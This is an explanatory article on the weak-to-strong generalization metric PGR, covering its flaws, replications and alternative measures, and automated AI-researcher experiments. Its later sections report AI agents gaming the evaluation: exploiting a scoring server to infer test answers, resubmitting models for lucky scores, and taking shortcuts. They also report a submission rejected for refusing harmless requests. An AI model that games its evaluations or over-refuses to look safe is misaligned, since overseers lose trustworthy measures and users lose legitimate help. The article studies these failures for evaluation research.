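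The usual ceiling is therefore not quite the most a student could achieve. On the averages in the table, the student recovered about 46% of the gap to the usual ceiling, but only 33% of the gap to the higher one. The higher ceiling is generous, because to reach it a student would have to know which of the two models to believe whenever they disagreed.

Goel and colleagues also found that students gained more when they and their supervisors tended to make different mistakes. This relationship weakened but remained after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models. A high PGR may therefore be partly due to a lucky pairing, and the same training method could do worse with another supervisor of equal accuracy.

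### EleutherAI's replication

OpenAI's GPT-4 models and ChatGPT preference data are private, so outsiders could not repeat the original experiments exactly. EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, ran its own version. The supervisor was Alibaba's Qwen1.5 0.5B, which has about 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has about 8 billion, or 16 times as many.

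EleutherAI used Burns and colleagues' language datasets and a few others, 25 in all. On four of them, every model was almost perfect, which left no gap to recover. On each of the other 21, the student beat its supervisor. EleutherAI measured performance by ROC AUC instead of accuracy. ROC AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen correct example than to a randomly chosen incorrect one. Its PGRs are therefore not directly comparable with OpenAI's, but the main finding held with different models and a different measure.

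The attempts to improve on ordinary training mostly failed. EleutherAI found no consistent benefit from training a fresh copy of the student on the first student's answers, or from removing or replacing suspicious labels using simple classifiers applied to the large model's internal activity. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but two statistical tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, too high to rule out chance.

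This is only weak evidence against the rise to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues found that improvement with far bigger students, and EleutherAI estimates that the original paper showed little effect for models of the size EleutherAI used. The replication supports the claim that students can outperform weak supervisors, but it doesn't settle whether the confidence loss works as well for models other than OpenAI's largest.

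EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. The failure of several fixes supports this only indirectly, because someone may still find a better one.

A student does not always beat its supervisor, either. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested supervisors that labeled data unlike their training data. On 11 of 19 kinds of distorted photograph, the student was less accurate than its supervisor, which makes the PGR negative. People who supervise a very capable AI may well also have to label work unlike anything they learned to judge.

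Because results varied so much between tasks and model sizes, EleutherAI concluded that developers can't assume a student has learned what they intended. They need to check the student's answers against more reliable ones than ordinary human supervision provides. Calculating PGR requires such reliable answers both to train the ceiling model and to score the student. For work that no person can evaluate, nobody could calculate PGR, and a developer would have to measure it on easier tasks and hope that the result carries over.

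## How can a weak method recover a large fraction of the gap?

PGR depends as much on the supervisor and the ceiling as it does on the student. With W for the weak supervisor's accuracy, S for the student's and C for the ceiling's:

PGR = (S − W) ÷ (C − W)

A method can recover a large fraction of the gap by bringing the student close to a properly trained ceiling, and it deserves credit for that. But the fraction also rises when the supervisor is very poor or the ceiling is too low.

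### The errors that remain

A student that is right on a share S of the questions is wrong on 1 − S. That error rate is the ceiling's own error rate, 1 − C, plus the student's shortfall from the ceiling, C − S. The shortfall is whatever part of the gap the student has not recovered, so:

Student's error rate = (1 − C) + (1 − PGR) × (C − W)

The last term is the avoidable error, which better supervision could remove. It depends on both the size of the gap and PGR.

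| | Wide gap | Narrow gap |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor (W) | 50% | 88% |
| Ceiling (C) | 90% | 90% |
| PGR | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Student (S) | 82% | 88.4% |
| Avoidable errors per hundred questions | 8 | 1.6 |
| All errors per hundred questions | 18 | 11.6 |

The student with a PGR of 0.8 makes five times as many avoidable errors as the student with a PGR of 0.2, so someone who needs a model to rely on today should choose the second student. A researcher looking for a promising training method should still prefer the one used on the wide gap, because it raised accuracy by 32 points, while the other raised it by less than half a point.

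PGR doesn't count the ceiling model's own errors against the student. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, tested ways of picking out a supervisor's more reliable labels. In one test, Meta's Llama 2 7B supervised the larger Llama 2 13B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The supervisor solved 5.8% of the problems, the best student 6.5% and the ceiling model 7.4%. The student's PGR was 0.43, even though it got 93.5% of the problems wrong. If it had recovered the whole gap, it would still have gotten 92.6% wrong.

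### Poor supervisors and poor ceilings

PGR can also be written as:

PGR = 1 − (C − S) ÷ (C − W)

In this form, we can see how PGR changes when the student's score stays the same. As long as that score is below the ceiling, lowering W widens the gap and raises PGR. Lowering C toward the student's score also raises PGR.

| Supervisor (W) | Student (S) | Ceiling (C) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 90% | 0.50 |
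| 50% | 80% | 90% | 0.75 |
| 70% | 80% | 82% | 0.83 |

All three students are equally accurate. Replacing the supervisor with one that answers at random on two-choice questions raises PGR from 0.50 to 0.75, and training the ceiling model badly raises it to 0.83.

A student's accuracy usually falls when its supervisor gets much worse. On Burns and colleagues' language tasks, PGR rose with better supervisors. But if the student relies mostly on what it already knew, its accuracy may hold steady, and a worse supervisor then raises PGR and makes the method look better.

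Guo and Yang trained Llama 3 8B on GSM8K twice, with a different supervisor each time, and the better supervisor led to the lower PGR.

| Supervisor | W | S | C | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.8% | 7.1% | 12.6% | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.6% | 9.2% | 12.6% | −2.43 |

The student that learned from Mistral solved more problems, but its PGR was far lower because Mistral was already close to the ceiling and the student did worse than Mistral. Both PGRs correctly show whether the student improved on its supervisor, but the student that learned from Mistral is the better choice of the two, despite its PGR of −2.43.

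The ceiling of 12.6% also looks too low. Burns and colleagues intended the ceiling to represent the strong model's full ability on a task. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B solved about 75% of GSM8K problems. The comparison is rough because Meta's training may have added new skills and the two papers prompted their models differently, but a model of this size can clearly do much better than 12.6%. Even a ceiling of 30% would have lowered the PGR of the student that learned from Llama 2 from 0.19 to 0.05.

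The ceiling can be low without any dishonesty, because researchers may spend months improving how they train the student and then train the ceiling model once, with ordinary settings.

### When the gap is small

If a supervisor scores 90%, the student 91% and the ceiling 92%, the PGR is 0.5. On a test of about 900 questions, each score has a standard error of about one point. Even if each true accuracy is within a point of the measured one, the true PGR could be very different from 0.5.

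| Supervisor (W) | Student (S) | Ceiling (C) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 92% | 0.5 |
| 91% | 90% | 92% | −1 |
| 89% | 92% | 91% | 1.5 |
| 91% | 92% | 91% | undefined |

When W and C are equal, the formula divides by zero, and when they are almost equal, small errors in the scores can give PGR almost any value. Errors matter less when the gap is wider. With a supervisor at 50%, a student at 70% and a ceiling at 90%, an error of one point in each score would move PGR only between 0.45 and 0.55. Testing all three models on the same questions reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but fractions of a two-point gap are still hard to interpret.

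EleutherAI avoided this problem by leaving out the four datasets on which every model scored above 0.999 out of 1. If the supervisor had scored 0.9992, the student 0.9991 and the ceiling 0.9993, PGR would have been −1, even though all three models were perfect for practical purposes. Leaving out such datasets is sensible, but setting a minimum gap before the experiment would be safer still, because nobody could then drop a task for its disappointing result.

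EleutherAI also left some extremely low PGRs off a graph comparing simple classifiers with the student, and said so. Leaving out only the low values makes a method look better than it is. The omission did little harm here, because EleutherAI still concluded that the classifiers did poorly.

The supervisor can even outscore the ceiling model. When Mistral 7B supervised Llama 3 8B on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Mistral scored 89.4% and the ceiling model 89.1%. Guo and Yang rightly marked PGR as invalid there, because when the gap is negative, worse students get higher PGRs. A student that scored 86.6%, below both the supervisor and the ceiling, would have had a PGR of about 9 (900%), while another that scored 90.0%, above both, would have had a PGR of about −2.

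### Students that pass the ceiling

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports several PGRs above 100%. The highest is 134%, for a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that learned competition math from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek chatbot. After this training, the larger model solved 22.4% of the 500 test problems.

Readers can work out the supervisor's score and the ceiling from the other results for these models. One version of the student had an accuracy of 16.8% and a PGR of 65.85%, and another had 21.8% and 126.83%. Each extra point of accuracy adds the same amount to PGR, so:

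C − W = (21.8 − 16.8) ÷ (1.2683 − 0.6585) ≈ 8.2 points

W = 16.8 − 0.6585 × 8.2 ≈ 11.4%

C = 11.4 + 8.2 = 19.6%

The best student therefore solved 112 problems and the ceiling model 98. A difference of 14 problems out of 500 could be due to chance, especially since the researchers tried three settings in the last round of training and the other two gave PGRs of about 120%. The student also got 388 problems wrong, which a PGR of 134% does not show.

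The student may have done so well because of how the researchers trained it. They first trained it only on problems that the supervisor answered consistently over ten attempts. The student then answered the discarded problems, and the researchers added back the ones it answered consistently. The ceiling model got ordinary training on correct solutions. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the labels with the effect of the extra steps, and a ceiling model trained with similar steps might have scored higher.

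Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, also trained a student that passed its ceiling, here on the harder levels of the same kind of competition problems. The student first trained on problems where its answer matched the supervisor's. It then learned to prefer solutions it was confident in over ones that were probably wrong, including the supervisor's. The ceiling model saw only correct solutions, so it could not learn from this contrast.

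The higher ceiling that Goel and colleagues estimated is weaker evidence that the usual ceiling is too low. Their students fell well short of the higher ceiling on average, and luck may explain some of the students' right answers to questions that the ceiling model missed. One check would be to train a second ceiling model on the same correct labels from a different random starting point, then test it on the questions that the original ceiling model got wrong and the supervisor got right. If it did about as well on these as the students did, the supervisor's knowledge would not be needed to explain the students' success.

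### What a median hides

Burns and colleagues reported the median PGR over 22 language tasks. PGR often takes extreme values, and a median keeps a few of them from dominating the result. But the median over 22 tasks can be 0.8 even if the student did worse than its supervisor on ten of them.

Burns and colleagues also plotted each task separately. The confidence loss brought students almost to the ceiling on many tasks, but on some it made little difference or made them worse. For confidentiality, the researchers replaced the dataset names in the plots with randomly ordered numbers, so readers cannot tell whether the tasks that went badly were about, for example, the tone of a film review or ethics.

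Guo and Yang published the scores behind each of their PGRs, so it is possible to see what a median would have hidden. These are the results for ordinary training, with Llama 2 7B supervising Llama 2 13B:

| | W | S | C | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.1% | 81.2% | 85.5% | 0.21 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 40.4% | 44.4% | 50.9% | 0.39 |
| ETHICS (moral judgments) | 79.0% | 67.2% | 84.2% | −2.25 |
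| GSM8K (school math) | 5.8% | 6.2% | 7.4% | 0.24 |
| Average accuracy | 51.3% | 49.8% | 57.0% | |

The median PGR is 0.22, which suggests that the student recovered about a fifth of the gap. But on average the student was less accurate than its supervisor, because it lost almost 12 points on moral judgments. That loss may be the most important result in the table, since the model is supposed to learn what people consider acceptable.

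Averaging the four PGRs instead gives −0.35. This reveals the problem, but a single task with a tiny gap can also ruin an average of PGRs. It is better to average the accuracies first and calculate PGR from those averages, which gives −0.28 here. A task with a gap of a tenth of a point then has almost no influence, while a large loss of accuracy still counts in full. This figure should still appear next to the worst individual result, because good results on other tasks can cancel out a bad one.

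### A student that ignores its supervisor

As the chess results showed, PGR leaves out the strong model's accuracy without its supervisor (U, for unsupervised). Suppose W is 60%, U is 78%, S is 80% and C is 90%. PGR is 0.67, because the student beat its supervisor by 20 of a possible 30 points. But the strong model could have beaten the supervisor by 18 points without any labels, so the supervisor's labels added only 2 points.

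Burns and colleagues tested how well their models did on seven of the language tasks with little or no training, using either a simple written prompt or a prompt with five correctly answered examples. Most models did badly, but accuracy rose steeply with size. With five examples, the largest models were competitive on many tasks with models trained on ground truth. Since five correct answers could draw out much of the largest models' existing ability, it is less impressive that thousands of flawed labels could do so too.

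The researchers suspected that pretraining leakage, where the models had already learned from text containing similar questions, helped prompting more than it helped training. Training with the confidence loss also generally did better than prompting with examples from the weak supervisor. The result therefore shows only that a high PGR can't establish how much the supervisor contributed, not that the supervisor was useless.

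*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) builds this concern into its definition of the problem. In its theory, a task is a real test of weak-to-strong learning only if neither the strong model's existing knowledge nor the weak labels would be enough alone, even with unlimited data. A good method has to combine the two and get closer to the right answers as data increases.

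Somerstep and colleagues then assume that the strong model already has the right ways of responding but uses them in the wrong proportions. Under this assumption, training on the weak labels leaves an error that more data can't remove, and so does label refinement, in which the strong model sees the weak labels and writes new ones. They describe another procedure that would remove the error in theory but say it may not be practical. On this account, PGR could stay below 1 however many weak labels a developer collected.

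Replacing W with U in the formula gives the share of the possible improvement over the unsupervised model that the student achieved. For Goel and colleagues' students, whose accuracy averaged 82.5%, the fraction recovered depends as much on the starting point as on the ceiling.

| | Usual ceiling (86.3%) | Higher ceiling (89.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from the supervisor (79.2%) | 46% | 33% |
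| Starting from the student before training (75.1%) | 66% | 52% |

In this experiment, the strong models started out below their supervisors, so PGR is the stricter of the two measures. It would have been the more generous one if the models had started above. A cautious researcher could measure from whichever starting point is higher.

### Two alternatives to PGR

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used an unsupervised starting point in a related experiment. They trained models on correct answers to easy questions and tested them on hard ones, as people might have to do if they could label only the easy part of a task. Their measure is the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

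SGR = (trained on easy questions − unsupervised) ÷ (trained on hard questions − unsupervised)

The equivalent for a student with a weak supervisor is (S − U) ÷ (C − U). In the example where U was 78%, this is 2 ÷ 12, or 0.17, compared with a PGR of 0.67.

A weakness of this measure is that U depends on how well the researchers prompt the unsupervised model. If a worse prompt had lowered U from 78% to 70%, the same student would have scored 0.5. The gap also shrinks as models become easier to prompt, so the problem of dividing by a small number returns.

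Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, propose a comparison with the same strong model after it has trained on a small number of true labels. Their outperforming ratio (OPR) is:

OPR = error of the strong model trained on a few true labels ÷ error of the student

A ratio above 1 means the student did better. The comparison is practical because the few true labels are the ones the researchers used to train the supervisor. A developer with enough true labels to train a weak supervisor could instead train the strong model on them directly. As Dong and colleagues point out, if OPR is below 1, training directly would give a better model and take less computing power.

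Their theory shows how PGR and OPR can disagree. Each model describes a question by a limited number of features. The supervisor learns some errors from random noise in its training labels. It passes these on to the student through the features they share. Errors that come from the supervisor's other features look random to the student, so they average out as the number of weak labels grows. When noise is the main source of error:

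Student's error = noise × [k + (b ÷ N) × (a − k)] ÷ (n − a − 1)

Here a is the number of features the supervisor uses, b is the number the student uses, and k is the overlap between the two sets of features. The supervisor has n true labels and the student has N weak ones. "Noise" is the variance of the random errors in the true labels, and the model's error is the average squared difference between its answer and the truth.

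Dong and colleagues ran simulations with a = 200 and b = 100. The table applies their formulas to these values, using 601 true labels and 10,000 weak labels as illustrative numbers. It gives errors as multiples of the noise.

| | Large overlap (k = 90) | Small overlap (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Strong model trained on 601 true labels | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Student's error | 0.23 | 0.03 |
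| Ceiling's error | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| PGR | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| OPR | 0.88 | 6.7 |

With a large overlap, the student recovers more than half of the gap, but the developer would have got better results by skipping the supervisor and training the strong model directly on the 601 true labels. In the simulations, students also beat their supervisors but did worse than the directly trained model. With a small overlap, the student could outperform both, although the directly trained model eventually overtook it as the number of true labels increased.

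OPR is no better than PGR as a sign that a model is safe to rely on, because cutting errors from 40% to 20% gives the same ratio, 2, as cutting them from 0.4% to 0.2%. OPR is also harder to apply when the supervisor is a person, who didn't learn the task from a fixed set of labels. Researchers would have to decide how many careful expert labels make a fair comparison, and a larger number would lower the ratio.

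### PGR with its parts

Most of these problems arise when people compare PGRs across tasks or models, or read PGR as a measure of quality. For one task and one pair of models, W and C are fixed, so as long as C is higher than W, ranking training methods by PGR gives the same order as ranking them by the student's accuracy.

Reporting W, S and C next to PGR makes most of the faults visible. A PGR of 0.83 sounds excellent on its own, but a reader who also sees that W is 70%, S is 80% and C is 82% may ask why the ceiling is so low. Guo and Yang's figure of −2.43 is hard to interpret without the scores, which show that the gap was only one point wide.

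Reporting the scores also helps readers tell different gaps apart. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read a model's answers from its internal activity. The classifier was right 72% of the time with an untrained model and 78% with a model that had first been trained on weak labels. Training the whole model on ground truth gave 82%. They correctly described the improvement as closing 60% of the gap, or 6 of the 10 points. But this 60% isn't a PGR, because the classifier learned from correct labels and the gap wasn't measured from the supervisor's score.

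Even with W, S and C, readers can't tell whether the student needed its supervisor, or whether the researchers put as much effort into the ceiling as into the student. They also need the strong model's score without the supervisor, its score after training on the few true labels available, and a description of how the researchers trained the ceiling model. In most experiments, these would take little extra work to add, since the researchers already have the models and the test questions.

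## What happens when the fraction itself becomes the goal?

Burns and colleagues had to guard against fitting their methods to the test questions. That risk was far greater in an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026. The AI agents' only task was to raise PGR, and they could check their score whenever they liked.

### Nine agents and a scoring server

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, open models with about 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers chose this pair because the gap between the two models was wide, the supervisor did better than chance, and each training run took less than two hours.

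They prepared three tasks, each with a second set of test questions that differed from the training questions.

| Task | Training and ordinary test questions | Second set of test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two chatbot answers | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Judge whether a math solution is correct | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Judge whether a program is correct | Easier problems from TACO | Harder problems from TACO |

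The agents competed on the chat task, and the researchers kept math and code for later. Each agent had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings, and access to a scoring server. The workspaces contained no correct answers, but an agent could send its student's predictions to the server any number of times and get back a PGR each time. The agents could therefore keep whatever scored best on the test questions, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set a tool for choosing between methods.

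Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. Starting each agent with a different, deliberately vague suggestion helped. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, and according to Anthropic their PGR was almost triple the researchers' instead of more than quadruple.

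The comparison was uneven because the researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had many more hours. But the agents' lead is much too large to be luck.

### How one of the methods works

In one of the simplest methods, the student trained first on the half of the labels in which the supervisor was most confident, then on all of them in smaller steps. This method had a PGR of 0.68.

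Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, corrects the supervisor's labels before the student learns from them:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which of two chatbot answers is better. Repeat with different wordings and with the answers in the opposite order, and record how strongly the model leans toward each.
2. Estimate how often the supervisor is wrong in different situations, such as when it is unsure or when the strong model disagrees. This step uses patterns in the two models' answers, not ground truth.
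3. Combine the strong model's preference with the supervisor's label to get a probability for each answer.
4. Train the student on these probabilities, use its predictions to correct the labels again, and repeat.

Suppose the strong model gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor picks B and is right on 60% of such questions. The probability that A is better is:

(0.8 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73

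The student therefore learns to favor A, although the label was B. If the strong model had given A only a 52% chance, the result would have been 0.42, which still favors B. The method can overrule the supervisor only where the strong model already has a fairly clear preference, so some of its high PGR probably reflects what the strong model had learned before it was trained on any labels.

### Higher scores without better supervision

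PGR doesn't depend on how a student reaches correct answers, and the agents found several ways to raise it that were unrelated to supervision. On the math task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and stopped using the supervisor. On the code task, agents sorted programs by which AI model had written them, because some models' programs were correct more often. They also wrote tests and ran the programs, which is a good way to check code but doesn't show whether a weak model can supervise a strong one.

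Other agents exploited the scoring server. Some trained the same model many times with different random starting points, kept the luckiest version, and used it to train the next. Some used small changes in the score to work out the correct answers to test questions they were unsure about.

Luck alone can raise the fraction a good deal. Suppose the gap is 20 points and chance typically moves a student's accuracy by one point, which moves PGR by 0.05. If an agent submits 100 equally good students, the highest PGR will be about 0.12 above the average.

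Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the score. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked one, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten for hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

A second set of test questions usually protects against shortcuts, but on math and code the shortcuts also worked on the second set, presumably because the researchers had built both sets the same way. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing any method that agents discover on entirely new datasets.

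### From chat to math, code and Claude Sonnet 4

They did this with two methods from the chat task, adjusting only the settings for each new task. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, which was still about double the researchers' own result. The second-best reached 0.75 on math but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained answers, which were much less accurate on code than on math.

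The researchers also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. The model's score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describe this as a test of the agents' best method. But the full study identifies the tested method as the one with a PGR of 0.78, so the trial provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

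Wen and colleagues trace the failure to the first step. On Anthropic's data, the untrained model leaned too weakly toward either answer to correct many labels, as in the 52% example above. They suspect they asked it the wrong way, by making it name A or B immediately, without reasoning first. They also think the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents used to develop them. One trial of one method can't show which explanation matters more.

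They conclude more broadly that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having ideas to designing evaluations, because agents can now produce and test ideas easily but will also exploit any weakness in the score. *Alignment is not solved* is fairly optimistic. It says PGR already makes progress measurable in some areas, including weak-to-strong generalization, and suggests that in others researchers could write a scoring guide, let agents optimize for it, and refine it until it is hard to game.

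*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, 2026) argues that optimization removes the mistakes reviewers notice, so those that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Refining a scoring guide works only if somebody notices each time an agent games it. In April, the researchers had correct answers and methods they could understand, but the agents' tricks still surprised them.

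### Perfection as the ceiling

In August 2026, a follow-up replaced PGR with a fraction that has a different ceiling. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 train small open models to avoid ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). No weak supervisor took part. The agents tried to increase the "safety headroom closed":

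Headroom closed = (score after training − score before training) ÷ (1 − score before training)

The 1 stands for a perfect score on the benchmark. Suppose a training method raises a model's score from 60% to 70%, and the best available training on correct answers would also have given 70%. The method has recovered the whole gap to the model trained on correct answers, but only a quarter of the gap to a perfect score.

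This removes some of PGR's faults. Nobody can raise the figure by training the ceiling model badly, and no method can score above 100%. When the score is a rate of good behavior, headroom closed is the share of the original failures that training removed. Closing 82% of the headroom cuts a failure rate of 50% to 9%, or a failure rate of 10% to 1.8%, so a reader still needs the starting score to know how many failures are left.

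The researchers also avoided very small gaps by using only benchmarks on which the untrained model scored below 0.9. Among the suitable models, they picked the one with the most room to improve.

The drawback is that a perfect score may be impossible. A benchmark may contain wrong answers, or a small model may lack the ability to do better. On sycophancy, the agents closed 26% of the headroom, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether they did poorly or came close to the best anyone could do with that model.

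Chen and colleagues' last experiment shows how much the choice of ceiling matters. Agents running Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. Anthropic's released version of Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. If the released version were the ceiling, the agents would have recovered 90% of the gap. But the agents were optimizing this particular test, and Chen and colleagues caution that it covers only ten failures, not alignment as a whole.

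For most of the study, the agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks for each failure. Their score was the geometric mean of the share of headroom they closed on each, which falls to zero if even one benchmark doesn't improve. On sycophancy, the best method closed 68% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33% on another. Its overall score was 26%, which implies about 8% on the third. An ordinary average would have been 36%, and would have given the agents less reason to work on the hardest benchmark.

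### Checks outside the score

The agents in this study submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions, so they could not work out the answers the way some agents did in April. They closed between 26% and 96% of the headroom, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents didn't know about. The methods the researchers selected for further tests still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

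Using several benchmarks seems to have been important. In a separate run, agents optimized for a single benchmark of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing. They closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second and −11.9% on a third. Similarly, when Anthropic trained a model on ethical dilemmas resembling those in a test, the model misbehaved less on the test but did no better on separate audits.

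Chen and colleagues' most independent check was Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI invents situations that might provoke bad behavior. A second AI rates the worst behavior in each conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is better. For two failures, the researchers used Petri to audit methods from different parts of the agents' leaderboard.

| Average Petri score | Deception | Prompt injection |
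|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method at the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method in the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the leaderboard did much better than those at the bottom, but the winners did little or no better than those in the middle. Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question because they audited only four methods for each failure.

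The headroom formula also works for these audits if a score of 1 counts as perfect. The winning method for prompt injection closed about 86% of the headroom in the audit, compared with 79% on the benchmarks. The winning method for deception closed only about 28% in the audit, compared with 82% on the benchmarks. Judged by the benchmarks alone, the two methods would have seemed about equally good.

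A method can also raise a safety score while damaging the model's other abilities. The researchers rejected methods that significantly reduced general abilities, but their tests could miss drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. The method that closed 96% of the headroom on reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) passed even though the model's accuracy on school math fell by 10 points.

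Refusing more requests is another easy way for a model to look safe. In a week-long run on a larger model, the researchers rejected the top submission, which scored 48, because it refused too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed all the checks scored 22.

An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the count excludes any cheating the monitor did not recognize.

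### Agents against 28 researchers

The August study also compared the agents with people. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety proposed 30 training methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

The researchers could not test or revise their proposals, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), adds that researchers at leading AI companies might have developed stronger ideas with more time and resources.

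The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human result is the baseline. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed 85% of the headroom on average over several runs, compared with 20% for the average human proposal. But it also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which must therefore have closed roughly two thirds of the headroom. A company deciding whom to ask for ideas would probably collect several proposals and use the best, so the smaller lead is the relevant one.

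### What a PGR of 0.97 justifies

A PGR of 0.97 for one pair of Qwen models is a good reason to try the method on other models and tasks. It is also strong evidence that agents can improve such a score quickly and cheaply, so it is worth building better scores for them to improve.

The 0.97 result doesn't justify expecting the same fraction elsewhere, since the same method reached only 0.47 on code. It also doesn't show that the student is accurate, because accuracy depends on the ceiling as well as the fraction.

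The score also depended on a server that had the correct answers. The students learned from weak labels, but the agents used the server to choose among methods. The experiment is meant to represent people supervising an AI on work that nobody can grade. They would have no such server and would have to rely on a method developed on other tasks. The results on math and code are the closest to that situation, but even there the researchers could adjust the settings for each task.

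## When does a fixed accuracy target show that oversight works?

A fixed accuracy target limits how many errors remain, while a gain in accuracy or a fraction of the gap closed does not. The harm from relying on a method depends on those remaining errors. A customer wrongly denied a refund loses the same amount even if the reviewers used to make more mistakes.

A fixed target also avoids the risk of a badly chosen comparison group. Rushing the unassisted readers increases the measured gain from assistance, and training the ceiling model carelessly increases PGR, but neither affects whether assisted people reach 95%. The experimenter still chooses the questions, scoring, answer key and target, and a poor choice of any of these can let a weak oversight method pass.

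### Questions that are too easy

In Bowman's 2022 experiment, assisted individuals scored 75.4% on MMLU, so a target of 90%, about the estimated accuracy of experts, would have been demanding. By 2026, several leading models scored above 90% on their own, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), and some developers had stopped reporting MMLU scores. A person could now meet the target by copying one of these models' answers without checking them. OpenTrust, the useless method in which the judge always believes the AI, would also meet it.

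In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models score near the highest score it seems to allow and too close together for the test to distinguish them. They found saturation in nearly half of 60 language benchmarks, more often in older ones. Saturation may mean that models have mastered the task, but on such a test, a person who copies the AI's answers scores about as well as one who checks them.

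A model that meets an accuracy target on one set of questions can miss it on a harder set. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which score answers during chatbot training, on new material. The models scored about 20 points lower on average than on an older benchmark. Part of the drop came from the format, because the models had to pick the right answer from four options instead of two. A model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 90% with two options and 85% with four. An accuracy target therefore means little without a description of the questions and the score that guessing would get.

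### When nearly every case is harmless

Suppose two reviewers judge the same 1,000 AI outputs, 950 harmless and 50 harmful. One approves everything. The other examines each output, catches 40 of the harmful ones, and wrongly rejects 95 of the harmless ones.

| | Approves everything | Examines each output |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs caught | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Harmless outputs rejected | 0 of 950 | 95 of 950 |
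| Accuracy | 95% | 89.5% |
| Weighted F1 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% |

When 95% of outputs are harmless, a reviewer who flags nothing meets a 90% accuracy target, while one who catches most of the harmful outputs can miss it by wrongly flagging too many harmless ones. Weighted F1 has the same problem. Like macro-F1, it calculates F1 separately for "harmful" and "harmless", but it weights each by its number of cases, so "harmless" counts for 95% of the score.

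Balanced accuracy averages the share of harmful outputs the reviewer catches and the share of harmless outputs the reviewer accepts. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) prefer it to macro-F1 in *Balanced Accuracy* because macro-F1 changes with the proportion of outputs that are harmful. If half of the outputs were harmful, the second reviewer's macro-F1 would rise from 0.69 to 0.85 with no improvement in skill, while balanced accuracy would stay at 85%.

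Their own example compares two AI judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which violated a policy.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations missed | 20 | 36 |
| False alarms | 133 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
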